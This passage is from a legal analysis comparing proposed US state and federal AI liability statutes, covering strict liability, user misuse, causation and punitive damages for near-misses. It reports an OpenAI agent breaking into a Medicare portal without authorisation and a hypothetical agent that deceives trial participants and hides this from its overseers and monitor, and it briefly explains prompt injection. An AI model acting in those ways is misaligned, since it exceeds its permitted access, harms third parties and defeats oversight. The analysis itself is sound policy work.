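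Without a number, whether a disruption counts depends on the word "significant". The act borrows a federal definition of critical infrastructure that covers systems vital to the whole country, and adds assets whose disruption would have a debilitating impact on the state. In a small state, one large hospital might qualify. Victims of a $5 million computer failure there would certainly plead significant disruption, and the $1 billion threshold wouldn't matter. If the example developer's $50 million accident were such an outage, its expected payment would return to $27 million.

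The text may also contain an editing error. It refers to "any model or asset" whose disruption would hurt the state, but "system or asset" would make more sense. Perhaps somebody replaced "system" with "model" throughout. A drafter should use "system" and add a measure of lost service, such as 50,000 people without power, water, emergency care or payments for 24 hours.

Other proposals limit strict liability to certain dangers rather than counting victims. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should* reports that the Legal Priorities Project, a research group, recommended to the US Senate that strict liability apply when AI is used in attacks on critical infrastructure or with a range of high-risk weapons. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI calls for strict liability at least for harm from building systems with unpredictable capabilities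 and uncontrollable behaviour.

If the statute lists the dangers it covers, the first victim can sue without waiting for more people to be harmed. Strict liability also doesn't depend on the size of the accident, so a developer gains nothing by keeping the damage just below a threshold. But a list will omit dangers that nobody foresaw. A test based on uncontrollable behaviour avoids that problem, but the parties will dispute in every case whether the model was out of control or merely performed badly.

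### Money, distress and reputation

Weil's main example for the Rhode Island bill involves people who lose money to an AI agent that steals identities, but the bill might not cover them. The Rhode Island General Assembly's H 5224 and the New York State Assembly's A 8833 apply to injuries that satisfy "the actual harm element of an ordinary negligence claim". American courts usually reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, with exceptions such as bad work by a lawyer or accountant, so the developer would argue that stolen money doesn't qualify.

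The victims can reasonably reply that courts generally reject these claims because the defendant owed no duty to prevent the loss, not because losing money is harmless. Both bills also apply to conduct that would be an intentional tort or a crime, which clearly includes theft. But if this reading removes the limit on duty, every shop that loses sales in an AI-caused blackout may have a claim, subject only to the rules on causation. Rhode Island's 2026 bill drops the reference to actual harm and covers "all injuries", which helps the theft victims but makes the liability even more open-ended.

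Ramakrishnan suggests a better boundary as a reform of negligence law, under which courts would recognise financial and emotional injury when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. A strict liability statute could adopt a similar test by covering financial loss or severe distress if the model's conduct would have been an intentional tort or a crime against the plaintiff if a person had done it. The identity theft victims could then recover, as could someone whom an agent blackmailed, but the shops in the blackout could not. The rule would also exclude the outsider in an example from Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work*, who loses money because an AI system makes a mistake that its user could not have foreseen. Excluding these losses is a real drawback, but without a limit of this kind, a single error could produce claims from everyone who did business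 with anyone it affected.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Congress, goes much further. It defines harm to include financial and reputational injury, mental anguish, emotional distress, the loss of a family member's companionship and the "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person". It isn't clear whether the offensiveness requirement also applies to distress or only to distorted behaviour. The definition fits lawsuits over chatbots that manipulate children, but combined with strict liability, it would make developers pay for many upsetting conversations.

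The ARCH Act has the opposite problem, because its financial test is "damage to property", which may not cover stolen money. If the example developer's $2 billion accident were a theft by its model, the victim would have lost property, but none would be damaged, so the developer's expected payment under the Act might be only $2 million. The RAISE Act covers "damage to, or loss of, property" and defines property to include intangible property. It also excludes falls in the value of shares, which is useful because a 0.1% fall in the shares of a trillion-dollar company wipes out $1 billion. A drafter should copy the RAISE Act's wording, including this exclusion, and add "money".

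All three Rhode Island and New York texts exclude defamation claims, again without a stated reason. The most likely reason is constitutional. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court barred states from holding publishers liable without fault for defaming private individuals, so strict liability for a chatbot's false statements would face a First Amendment challenge, at least on matters of public concern. A practical reason is that chatbots make false statements about people often enough that strict liability could produce an enormous number of small suits.

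As written, the exclusion is easy to avoid. If a chatbot falsely calls someone a criminal, that person might sue for "false light", a privacy claim that many states recognise for misleading portrayals. The statute could instead exclude any claim for reputational harm caused by a false statement. It should not exclude every claim that involves falsehood, because that would let developers escape liability for fraud.

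### Users and strangers

The 2025 bills protect only "a non-user". Weil sees less need to protect users because they can pressure a developer by switching to a competitor, but accepts that this works less well when harms are hard to detect or switching is difficult.

The argument that users can choose safer products is weakest for the people who have brought some of the best-known suits. A teenager in crisis is unlikely to compare the safety records of chatbots. Rose supported the 2026 bill partly because AI can encourage users to harm themselves. The 2025 text would not help those users. According to Ramakrishnan, legislatures that have changed tort rules for AI developers have mostly had harms such as chatbot-induced suicide in mind.

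H 8052 covers all users, including businesses, so an accounting firm could sue if an AI agent deleted its files, even though it chose the product and could have kept backups and negotiated a warranty. Strict liability would do little in such cases except raise the price for everyone. TechNet complains that the bill creates exposure "difficult to predict, mitigate, or insure against", and lost business data would be a large part of that exposure. It seems better to make developers strictly liable to users for death and bodily injury, and leave users' financial losses to contracts and existing law.

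A statute that distinguishes users from strangers has to define "user", which none of these bills does. TechNet asked in 2025 whether the word meant deployers, consumers or both. Suppose a hospital uses a model to set drug doses, and a patient types questions into it. An injured patient can sue if only the hospital counts as a user, but not if the patient does too. The 2025 bills also deny strict liability if a user could reasonably have anticipated the model's conduct. A broad definition therefore reduces the number of people who can sue and increases the number whose foresight defeats a claim.

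The phrase "a non-user of the covered model" could also exclude victims who use the model for unrelated purposes. If someone asks a popular model for recipes, and a stranger's agent running on the same model empties that person's bank account, the developer could argue that the victim is a user and therefore not protected. For the most popular models, this reading would exclude a large part of the public. The bills could avoid it by protecting "any person other than the one whose instructions the system was carrying out when it caused the injury".

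This table assumes that the developer is covered and that the model did something wrongful that no user intended or could have anticipated.

| Event | ARCH Act | H 5224 and A 8833 | H 8052 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent steals $40,000 from a stranger | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| A chatbot's encouragement leads its user to suicide | Covered only as one of 100 deaths | Not covered | Probably covered |
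| An attack destroys $2 billion of other people's equipment | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A day-long blackout costs shops $300 million in sales | Probably covered, as infrastructure | Doubtful | Possibly covered |
| A false accusation ruins a stranger's career | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### Governments, groups and people in other states

Some large harms would leave nobody with enough reason to sue alone. For example, an agent might take $20 from each of 60 million people, a total of $1.2 billion. The ARCH Act therefore allows class actions and suits by the state attorney general, who could seek injunctions, civil penalties and "other appropriate relief". The act would be clearer if it also listed damages on behalf of residents. The AI LEAD Act lets individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation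 Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. The Rhode Island and New York bills have no such provision.

Governments may also be among the main victims. In an epidemic, a state could spend more on testing, vaccines and emergency care than all the private plaintiffs lose combined. Courts often refuse to let governments recover the cost of emergency services from whoever caused the emergency, so a statute meant to make developers pay for pandemics should expressly allow them to.

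The ARCH Act gives people outside the enacting state broad rights to sue. It applies if a resident suffered the harm, if any of the harm occurred in the state, or if the model was merely available there. Victims of an accident in Ohio could rely on Vermont's version of the act because people in Vermont could buy access to the model. A court may well refuse to apply it, since the Constitution limits a state's power to apply its own law to events with so little connection to the state. Counting out-of-state deaths towards the threshold is easier to defend. A catastrophe that kills 5,000 people nationwide might kill only ten in Vermont, and their families should not lose their claims because the other victims lived elsewhere. The statute could count harm anywhere towards the threshold but limit recovery to residents and people who suffered harm in the state.

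## What the victim must still prove and which defences remain

The texts that impose strict liability differ on what a person with the right to sue must still prove. Under the ARCH Act, the victim of a catastrophe must prove only that a frontier model caused it. Under the Rhode Island and New York bills, the victim must also prove that the model did something that would be wrongful if a person did it. Neither rule depends on how careful the developer was.

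### Judging the model as if it were a person

Rhode Island's 2025 bill, H 5224, applies when the model's conduct "would satisfy the elements of negligence or any intentional tort or crime" if an adult human of sound mind had engaged in it. New York's A 8833 and Rhode Island's 2026 bill, H 8052, use the same test.

This works much like an employer's liability for its staff. If a delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the cyclist can collect from the delivery company even if it chose and trained the driver carefully, but must first prove that the driver was careless. The bills are harsher in one respect. An employer generally owes nothing when an employee does something unconnected with the job, but a developer would be liable for an agent that abandoned its task and broke into a stranger's computers. That seems right, since a model that pursues aims nobody gave it is one of the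 main dangers such a statute should cover.

Juries judge human conduct every day, so the test gives them a familiar question. The victim doesn't have to explain how the model works inside or find a flaw in its training.

The test works less well when no human does the job. Suppose a model balances the load on thousands of power lines several times a second and makes a choice that blacks out a city. The victims would have to prove that a person who made that choice would have been negligent, though no person could have made it. The test may also require too little knowledge. Negligence law expects people with special knowledge to use it, but "an adult human of sound mind" suggests someone ordinary. A developer could argue that its model, which was trained on most of the medical literature, wasn't negligent when it missed a drug interaction that any pharmacist knows. A better comparison would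 be with "a competent person performing the same task with the same information and abilities".

### The presumption about mental states

Many torts and crimes depend on what the defendant knew or wanted. A victim can't easily prove what a model knew, and people disagree about whether models know anything. All three bills avoid that dispute by having the jury decide whether a person who did the same things in similar circumstances would have had the required state of mind. If so, the jury presumes that the model had it too, and the developer can't argue in its defence that AI systems can't have mental states.

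Under these bills, the developer can rebut the presumption only with evidence that persuades the jury. In many courts, by contrast, a presumption drops out of the case once the other side offers enough evidence against it. If an agent emptied a stranger's bank account, the developer might produce the agent's written reasoning to show that it mistook the account for its user's. The jury would then have to decide whether that reasoning was an accurate record of why the agent acted.

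The presumption applies only to "torts", while the main test also covers crimes. A developer could argue that a victim who relies on a computer crime law must therefore prove the model's knowledge without the presumption. The victim would answer that the main test already assumes a human state of mind, because it treats the model's conduct as if a person had done the same thing. Changing "torts" to "torts or crimes" would settle the dispute.

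### The standard-of-care defence

A developer can avoid strict liability under the 2025 texts by proving that its model met the standard of care for "humans who perform the same function". A victim who has proved that the model was negligent will usually have disproved this already, so the defence matters mainly for intentional torts that don't require carelessness. For example, someone who takes a neighbour's bicycle, honestly and reasonably believing it to be their own, may still have to pay for it. If an AI agent made a similar mistake about a stranger's property, the defence could excuse its developer.

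A human benchmark gives developers no reason to make a model safer than a careful person. Suppose unavoidable dosing errors by careful pharmacists kill ten patients a year. A model doing the same work would kill six, and an improvement costing $5 million a year would cut that to two. At $10 million a death, the four lives saved each year are worth $40 million. A developer that had to pay for every death its model caused would make the improvement. Under the Rhode Island and New York bills, if the model's conduct met the human standard in all six cases, the developer would owe nothing for the deaths and would not make the improvement.

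Making the developer pay for every death also has a drawback. Even after the improvement, the developer would have to recover at least $25 million a year from hospitals, while nobody would be liable for the ten deaths the pharmacists caused without fault. Some hospitals would keep the pharmacists for that reason, and more patients would die. The defence therefore makes sense for routine work in which AI replaces careful people. It is much harder to justify for catastrophes, because hardly any job that people do carefully carries a 0.01% yearly chance of a trillion-dollar loss.

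### The capabilities-failure defence

All three bills also protect a developer when a model merely fails to do what its user expected. For example, a user might expect a model that reads scans to find a tumour that no competent radiologist would have seen. A person who missed that tumour would have done nothing wrong, so the bills do not hold the developer liable when the model misses it.

This defence is redundant but harmless in the 2025 texts. The victim must already prove that the model's conduct would have been wrongful if a person had done it, and the defence applies only if it would not have been. The drafters may have included it to reassure developers that the bill doesn't make them guarantee performance.

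The effect is very different in Rhode Island's H 8052, which makes each defence an "absolute defense to liability, including liability under the common law or existing statutes". Both would therefore defeat a victim's claims about the developer's own conduct.

Suppose a developer advertises that its scan reader finds 95% of tumours, although its own tests show 70%. The model misses a tumour that an ordinary radiologist would also have missed, and the patient dies. At present the family could sue over the false claim, or over the decision to sell a model the developer knew was unreliable. Under H 8052 the developer could answer that the model fell short of expectations but did nothing that would be negligent in a human.

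Self-driving cars would raise the same problem. A car's software might brake as quickly as a careful driver would and still crash when an inexpensive design change would have prevented it. Under current law, the victim can argue that the developer should have adopted the safer design. H 8052 would let the developer defeat that claim by proving that the software drove as well as a person.

In cases like these, H 8052 would leave victims worse off than they would be without it, though TechNet still opposed the bill. A court might limit the harm to victims, since the defences refer to a "covered model" that the bill never defines, and a state law can't abolish federal claims. But a drafter shouldn't rely on a court to do this. The 2025 wording, "an affirmative defense to strict liability", leaves existing claims intact. The statute should also expressly preserve a victim's other claims, as the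 Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act does.

### When the user meant it, or should have seen it coming

Strict liability does not apply under the 2025 texts if the user, or an intermediary that modified the model, intended the harmful conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. Under H 8052, it does not apply if the user or such an intermediary intended the conduct, or if the conduct resulted from their negligence.

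People often anticipate a risk without being negligent, so the 2025 texts and H 8052 can lead to different results. For example, a hospital might know that its model sometimes recommends a dangerous dose, and so have a pharmacist check every prescription. If a bad dose gets through despite the pharmacist's reasonable care, the developer isn't strictly liable under the 2025 texts, because the hospital could have anticipated the error, but is strictly liable under H 8052, because the hospital wasn't negligent.

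The 2025 wording also protects victims less as models acquire a bad reputation. Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026), an AFP report, lists break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After enough of these stories, a developer could argue that anybody who gives an agent internet access can reasonably anticipate that it will hack something. It could strengthen the argument by publishing a long list of what its model might do. More dangerous models would have longer lists, so fewer claims over them would succeed. H 8052 handles this better, because a user who knows about a small risk and takes sensible precautions is not negligent.

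Under H 8052's wording, even slight negligence by the user seems to defeat the whole strict liability claim. Suppose a small shop carelessly leaves a password where its agent can find it, and the agent uses the password to steal $2 billion from the shop's bank. Unless the bank can prove that the developer was negligent or that its product was defective, it can collect only what the shop has. A better rule would bar the claim only when the user intended the conduct or knew it was likely, and would let the court account for ordinary carelessness when dividing the damages.

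All three texts also seem to make the victim prove that the user did not intend the conduct. If an agent attacks someone's computers, the victim may have no idea who was using it, let alone what that user wanted. The developer has the account records and, unless it published the model's weights, probably the instructions too. The statute should therefore make the developer prove that the user intended the conduct.

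None of the texts deals clearly with a stranger who tricks the model. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email, and an agent reads and follows them. The attacker intended the harm but is neither the agent's customer nor a company that modified it, so the exclusion shouldn't apply. A developer would reply that anyone who gives a model instructions is a user. Even if that argument failed, the developer could argue that a human assistant might have fallen for the same trick without being negligent. Drafters could settle the first point by stating that a person who manipulates a model without its operator's permission is not a user.

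### Causation and nothing else

Under the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act, the model's state of mind is irrelevant. Unlike the Rhode Island bill, which has the jury imagine a human mind, the Act has no human-conduct test. It also has no defence based on the model's standard of care, and a developer can't argue that the model "acted autonomously, acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design".

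The act has no misuse exception either. Its stated purposes include giving victims a remedy without proof of the "absence of human control", which strongly suggests that a developer would be liable even if a terrorist directed the model. But the act requires that the model "caused" the harm, and American courts sometimes treat a deliberate crime as breaking the causal link between an earlier actor's conduct and the injury. The label "abnormally dangerous" may help victims. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), the Alaska Supreme Court held a company strictly liable for an explosion at its explosives storage site, even though thieves had set it off to hide a theft. Courts elsewhere may not agree, so a drafter who wants to cover misuse should add "including harm that results from another person's deliberate use of the model".

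Causation is also difficult to prove when a model helps someone do damage rather than doing it itself. Suppose a group wants to release a pathogen, and a model's advice raises its chance of success from 2% to 5%. If the attack succeeds, the probability that it needed the model's help is (5 − 2)/5, or 60%. Civil courts generally require the victim to prove that causation is more likely than not, so the developer pays for all the damage. If the group's chance without the model had been 3%, the probability would be (5 − 3)/5, or 40%, and the developer would pay nothing.

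Across many such plots, this rule makes the developer pay too much when the probability that an attack would have failed without its model is above 50%, and too little when it is below. If the model raises the chance of success from 2% to 5%, a hundred plots would produce five successful attacks on average, and the developer would pay for all five although its model accounted for three. If the model raises the chance from 3% to 5%, it would account for two attacks and the developer would pay for none. A statute could instead make the developer pay in proportion to that probability. For a $2 billion attack, the developer would pay $1.2 billion in the first case and $800 million in the second. This would give developers a better incentive, but experts would have to estimate how likely the group was to succeed without the model, and such estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

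To see how much the choice of test matters, suppose that deliberate misuse accounts for half of each of the example developer's risks, wrongful conduct that no user intended or could have anticipated for 30%, and failures that would be blameless in a human for the remaining 20%. Ignoring other legal claims, and assuming that victims can always prove their case, the expected payments are:

| Test | Expected yearly payment |
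|---|---|
| Causation only, for harm of any size | $27 million |
| ARCH Act, which covers only catastrophes | $22 million |
| H 5224 or A 8833 | $8.1 million |
| Negligence, if the developer took reasonable care | Nothing |

The shares are invented, and real ones would probably vary by risk. If the trillion-dollar risk consisted entirely of terrorists using the model to make a pathogen, the 2025 texts would give the developer no extra reason to prevent it.

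### Defects, reasonable care and honest mistakes

Under the U.S. Senate's AI LEAD Act, a claimant in strict liability must prove that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone "used or misused" it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Foreseeable misuse therefore helps the claimant, but the developer is not liable for it unless the product was defective. Under the 2025 state texts, by contrast, misuse that the user could have foreseen defeats the claim.

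It isn't obvious what counts as a defect in a model that can write both a poem and a computer virus. For claims based on bad design, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill also lets a court infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause. That would help victims who can't see inside a model, but the bill allows the inference for the careless design claim and not for the strict liability claim. A drafter who borrows the clause should extend it to strict liability.

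The Vermont General Assembly's *liability standards for developers and deployers of artificial intelligence systems* (H.792, 2026) is a negligence bill, so the plaintiff must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. In a design case, the plaintiff must also prove that the developer knew or should have known of the danger, and that a practical alternative would have reduced it without significantly impairing the product's usefulness. A developer that tests its system, mitigates foreseeable risks and makes various disclosures gets a rebuttable presumption that the product isn't defective. This gives developers a reason to document their safety work, but they also hold most of the evidence a plaintiff needs to rebut the presumption.

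H.792 also has a serious drafting error. The plaintiff must prove, among other things, that "the developer accounted for both intended uses and reasonably foreseeable unintended uses". Under a literal reading, a victim loses if the developer never thought about misuse. The drafters surely meant "failed to account for".

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model act falls somewhere between strict liability and negligence. According to *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a clause-by-clause commentary, the act imposes strict liability with an exception for "bona fide error". The developer can't defend itself by arguing that it released the model as open source or that nobody could have foreseen the model's misalignment, meaning its pursuit of aims the developer did not want. In federal debt-collection law, a bona fide error is an unintentional violation that happened despite procedures reasonably adapted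 to avoid it. If the phrase had the same meaning for AI, a careful developer would usually escape liability, and the statute would be close to negligence with the burden of proof on the developer.

Ramakrishnan proposes a more modest change to negligence law. When a model's behaviour closely resembles an intentional tort or crime, the plaintiff could reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. This borrows the attractive part of the Rhode Island test, which is that the victim can start from what the model did. But the developer could still avoid liability by persuading the jury that it took reasonable care, so it would have less reason to look for precautions that nobody has yet adopted.

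### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on government emails and text messages. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without its public models' usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then got the portal's server, which belongs to the government agency Services Australia, to carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file.

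OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or had deleted anything. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation "during internal training and evaluation". According to Gulf News, Defence Minister Richard Marles said the agent "scaled the fence" when it didn't get the information it was looking for.

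To apply the texts to this case, we assume that the portal belonged to an agency of the state whose text applies, that the model was large enough to meet every compute and cost threshold, and that the agency spent $2 million on investigation and repairs. None of these assumptions has been established in the real case.

Under the Rhode Island and New York bills, the agency would have a good case on the model's conduct. A person who broke into a government server after failing to get data elsewhere would very probably commit a crime, and perhaps also the tort of interfering with someone else's property. The presumption would supply the intent for the tort. OpenAI could try to rebut it by pointing to the agent's reasoning, for example if the agent had treated the reporting interface as open to the public. The two defences look weak, because a careful human researcher who couldn't find a spending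 figure would not hack the server, and the agent hardly lacked capability. The agency might still have trouble recovering the $2 million, because the 2025 texts may not cover purely financial loss.

The misuse clause is the more awkward obstacle, because the agent's users were presumably OpenAI's own staff. Under H 5224 and A 8833, OpenAI could argue that its staff should have anticipated a break-in by an agent with internet access and without the usual safeguards. Under H 8052, the agency would have to show that the hack did not result from negligence by OpenAI's staff, so OpenAI could defend itself by arguing that they were careless. The agency could then sue for negligence and use that argument against OpenAI, but a strict liability statute shouldn't make this necessary. The change already suggested for A 8833, excluding the developer and its employees from the definition of "user", would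 fix all three texts.

| Text | What the agency would have to prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| H 5224 and A 8833 | Wrongful conduct by human standards that OpenAI's staff could not have anticipated | Uncertain |
| H 8052 | The same conduct, without negligence by OpenAI's staff | Uncertain |
| ARCH Act | That the model caused a catastrophe | Claim fails |
| AI LEAD Act, strict liability claim | A defect when OpenAI sold or distributed the product | Claim probably fails |
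| Vermont H.792 | Lack of reasonable care and a practical safer design | Possible |

The ARCH Act claim fails because reading some files falls far below its severity threshold. If the same agent had shut down a national payment system, the victims would need to prove only causation. OpenAI's explanation that its models "took actions we did not intend" would not be a defence.

The AI LEAD Act applies its test to a product at the time of sale or distribution, and OpenAI seems to have neither sold nor distributed this agent. Vermont's definition of a developer includes companies that build systems for internal use, but its design test also applies at the time the product left the developer's control. If the agency overcame these timing requirements, the safeguards on OpenAI's public models would be good evidence that a safer design existed. OpenAI would reply that it needs to test models without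 those safeguards.

The timeline also shows that a victim may depend on the developer to prove causation. OpenAI had identified the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, and the agency confirmed the vulnerability five days later. Without that email, Services Australia might never have learned that an AI agent had been in its server, or whose agent it was. A strict liability statute should require developers to keep records of what their agents do. If a developer destroys those records, the court should presume that its model caused the harm.

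### Should a developer pay for its users' crimes?

The main dispute over what the victim must prove concerns deliberate misuse. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes giving developers who submit to private, government-licensed auditors immunity from tort suits over misuse by their customers. The immunity would not protect reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers. It also wouldn't cover a developer's own internal use, so OpenAI could still be sued in a case like the Medicare one.

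Ball mainly argues that AI is becoming a platform for everything else, like electricity or the telephone network. When a fraudster phones thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company. Ball imagines a world of apes where one finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence and starts selling the water. If the seller had to pay for all the harm anyone later did with that intelligence, the "cognition industry" wouldn't last long. A foreseeability requirement wouldn't help much, because almost any human act is a foreseeable use of intelligence.

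Ball adds that victims will sue whoever has the most money. For example, Manus, an agent released by the Chinese start-up Monica AI, used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Someone harmed by Manus would find Anthropic the easiest target, however small its part in the harm.

These arguments address negligence bills such as SB 1047. They apply with more force to a statute like the ARCH Act, under which even a developer with excellent safeguards would be liable for a terrorist's attack.

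Weil's published defences of liability respond to other critics, such as Frazier, but they also suggest a reply to Ball. Weil favours liability chiefly because it directly addresses the main policy problem with frontier AI. Weil's arguments about open models, that developers should restrict dangerous ones and can pay for the harm caused by worthwhile ones, apply equally to paid services. Someone killed in an attack had no say in who got access to the model. A reader commenting on an earlier essay by Ball, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, similarly argues against leaving liability to contracts because an injured third party never had a contract with the developer.

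The comparison with electricity seems weak for models that a developer runs on its own servers. A power company can't tell whether a customer is heating a house or running a scam, but an AI developer can screen requests, refuse them and close accounts. Ball's list of safeguards for frontier developers includes monitoring for illicit requests. Ball also accepts that a developer should bear some of the cost if its agents enable 10,000 frauds in a day, but wants audits rather than tort suits to bring that about. The comparison is much stronger for published weights, because the developer can't see or stop what users do with them.

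Ball and the Future of Life Institute are closer on large harms than their proposals suggest. One variant of Ball's scheme would limit full immunity to incidents with less than, say, $500 million in property damage. Above that, developers would get only a presumption that they had taken reasonable care, or no protection at all. H 5224, which Weil helped to design, moves partway towards Ball's position by leaving deliberate misuse to negligence law, whatever the size of the harm.

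A drafter could use the human-conduct test to make developers liable for some misuse but not all of it. For harms above a set size, the statute would drop the misuse exclusion but keep the requirement that the model's conduct would have been a tort or a crime if a person had done it. A human assistant who knowingly wrote phishing emails for a fraudster or helped a terrorist choose a pathogen would be an accomplice, but one who answered an innocent-looking chemistry question would not. The developer would therefore pay when its model gave help that a decent person would have refused. Attackers could still split a plan into harmless-looking questions and put them to different models. The developers would owe nothing for that help unless the victims could show that one of the models had enough information to identify the plan.

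## Punitive damages for near-misses and civil penalties

Strict liability alone leaves $98 million of the example developer's $125 million in expected yearly harm uncompensated, because a trillion-dollar catastrophe would bankrupt the company. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes to "pull forward" the unpaid liability into cases where the harm is small enough to compensate. If a small accident showed that a much larger one could easily have happened, the developer would owe punitive damages for the larger risk on top of compensation for the actual harm.

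Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers and from the weaker AI system that monitors it. One hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. Suppose the court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the 100 participants, so each would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000. The developer was lucky that the system revealed itself when it had caused only $10 million of harm. Another system might have behaved well until it could do much more damage.

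Punitive damages would cover only risks too large for ordinary compensation to deter. Weil said in the AXRP podcast episode *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that insurance policies top out at around $10 billion. Courts could start with a low threshold like that and raise it for a developer that proved it could insure more. The example developer has no insurance, so its threshold is its $20 billion of assets.

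### Weil's formula

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil sets out a formula for the punitive damages that one plaintiff should receive:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the plaintiff's punitive damages.
- N is the expected harm, from the developer's conduct, that is too large for anyone to collect.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected harm that the developer could compensate.
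- EP is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, meaning how far the risk falls, in proportion, when precautions reduce injuries of that kind.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the harms that the developer could compensate.

In the clinical trial, N is $2 billion, each participant suffered a hundredth of the harm, and the elasticities are the same for everyone, so S is $20 million.

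The elasticities concentrate punitive damages on accidents whose prevention would also reduce catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. Suppose a model recommends a wrong dose because its drug database is out of date. Updating the database prevents the injury but does nothing about catastrophes, so EP is close to zero and the patient gets almost no punitive damages. EP is higher in the clinical trial case, because a developer that wants to stop its agents from deceiving their overseers will probably have to make them more honest in general. Without this adjustment, developers would have as much reason to update their databases as to make their agents more honest.

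### What a near-miss would cost the example developer

Suppose that a fifth of the example developer's $50 million accidents are near-misses, so that a near-miss happens in 2% of years, and that preventing the other accidents would not reduce the trillion-dollar risk. The award for each near-miss must then be $98 million ÷ 0.02, or $4.9 billion, to average $98 million a year, which makes it 98 times the compensation.

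The formula gives the same answer. Expected compensable harm is $25 million a year, of which near-misses account for $1 million. EP is 1 for near-misses and 0 for everything else, so its harm-weighted average is 0.04. The award is $98 million × (50/25) × (1/0.04), or $4.9 billion.

The developer could pay this out of its $20 billion, and its total expected payment would rise to $125 million a year, equal to the full expected harm. It would also buy the $1.5 million safety measure that it refused under strict liability alone. The measure would halve both the trillion-dollar risk and the near-miss award, saving the developer $50 million a year, which equals the measure's benefit to society.

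The statute should require CT to be estimated as the compensable harm expected when the developer released the model, taking into account the chance that no near-miss would occur. Weil suggests that estimating CT is mostly a matter of adding up the harm the system actually did, as the clinical trial example does, but that works only if the near-miss was certain to happen. If a court used the $50 million of actual harm from the near-miss, the award would be $98 million. With a 2% chance of having to pay it, the developer would expect to pay less than $2 million a year for a $98 million risk.

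### Constitutional limits

An American jury probably couldn't award 98 times the compensation, because the Due Process Clause limits punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court threw out a $2 million award to the buyer of a car that BMW had repainted and sold as new. FindLaw's *Punitive Damage Awards Scrutinized after Supreme Court Decision* lists the three things the Court told judges to consider: how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to actual harm, and the civil or criminal penalties for similar conduct. The Court called the 500-to-1 ratio "breathtaking". It said reprehensibility was "perhaps most important", and noted that BMW had caused only economic harm and hadn't recklessly disregarded anyone's safety.

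*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) added what FindLaw's *The Upcoming Supreme Court Argument Involving Punitive Damages Awards and Big Tobacco* calls the "single digit ratio" standard. The Court also suggested that when compensatory damages are already substantial, the Constitution may limit punitive damages to the same amount. A developer facing $50 million in compensatory damages would certainly argue that this lower limit applies.

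At nine times the compensation, the near-miss award would be $450 million, and the developer's expected payment would rise only from $27 million to $36 million a year. The limit also distorts the developer's incentives, because the award no longer depends on the catastrophic risk. Halving that risk would reduce the formula's award from $4.9 billion to $2.45 billion, but under the limit the developer would pay $450 million either way, so it would again refuse the $1.5 million safety measure. It would still save $5 million a year by making near-misses half as common, even if the catastrophe remained just as likely. A near-miss rule with a single-digit limit could therefore reward developers for preventing near-misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

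The best precedent for a larger award is *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). TXO, an oil and gas company, used a worthless deed to try to reduce the royalties it owed Alliance. The jury awarded $19,000 for Alliance's legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages, a ratio of 526 to 1, and the Supreme Court upheld the award. Justice Stevens wrote that courts may consider the harm the scheme would have caused if it had succeeded and the possible harm to other victims. He quoted a state court's example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses, for which a jury could reasonably award thousands of dollars in punitive damages. The example closely resembles Weil's idea of a near-miss.

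But only two other justices joined that part of the opinion. Justice Kennedy voted to uphold the award because TXO had acted with malice, but he thought the trial record did not properly support an award based on potential harm. A plaintiff in a near-miss case should therefore give the jury detailed evidence of the catastrophic risk. Even then, a developer that had taken reasonable care would look much less reprehensible than TXO.

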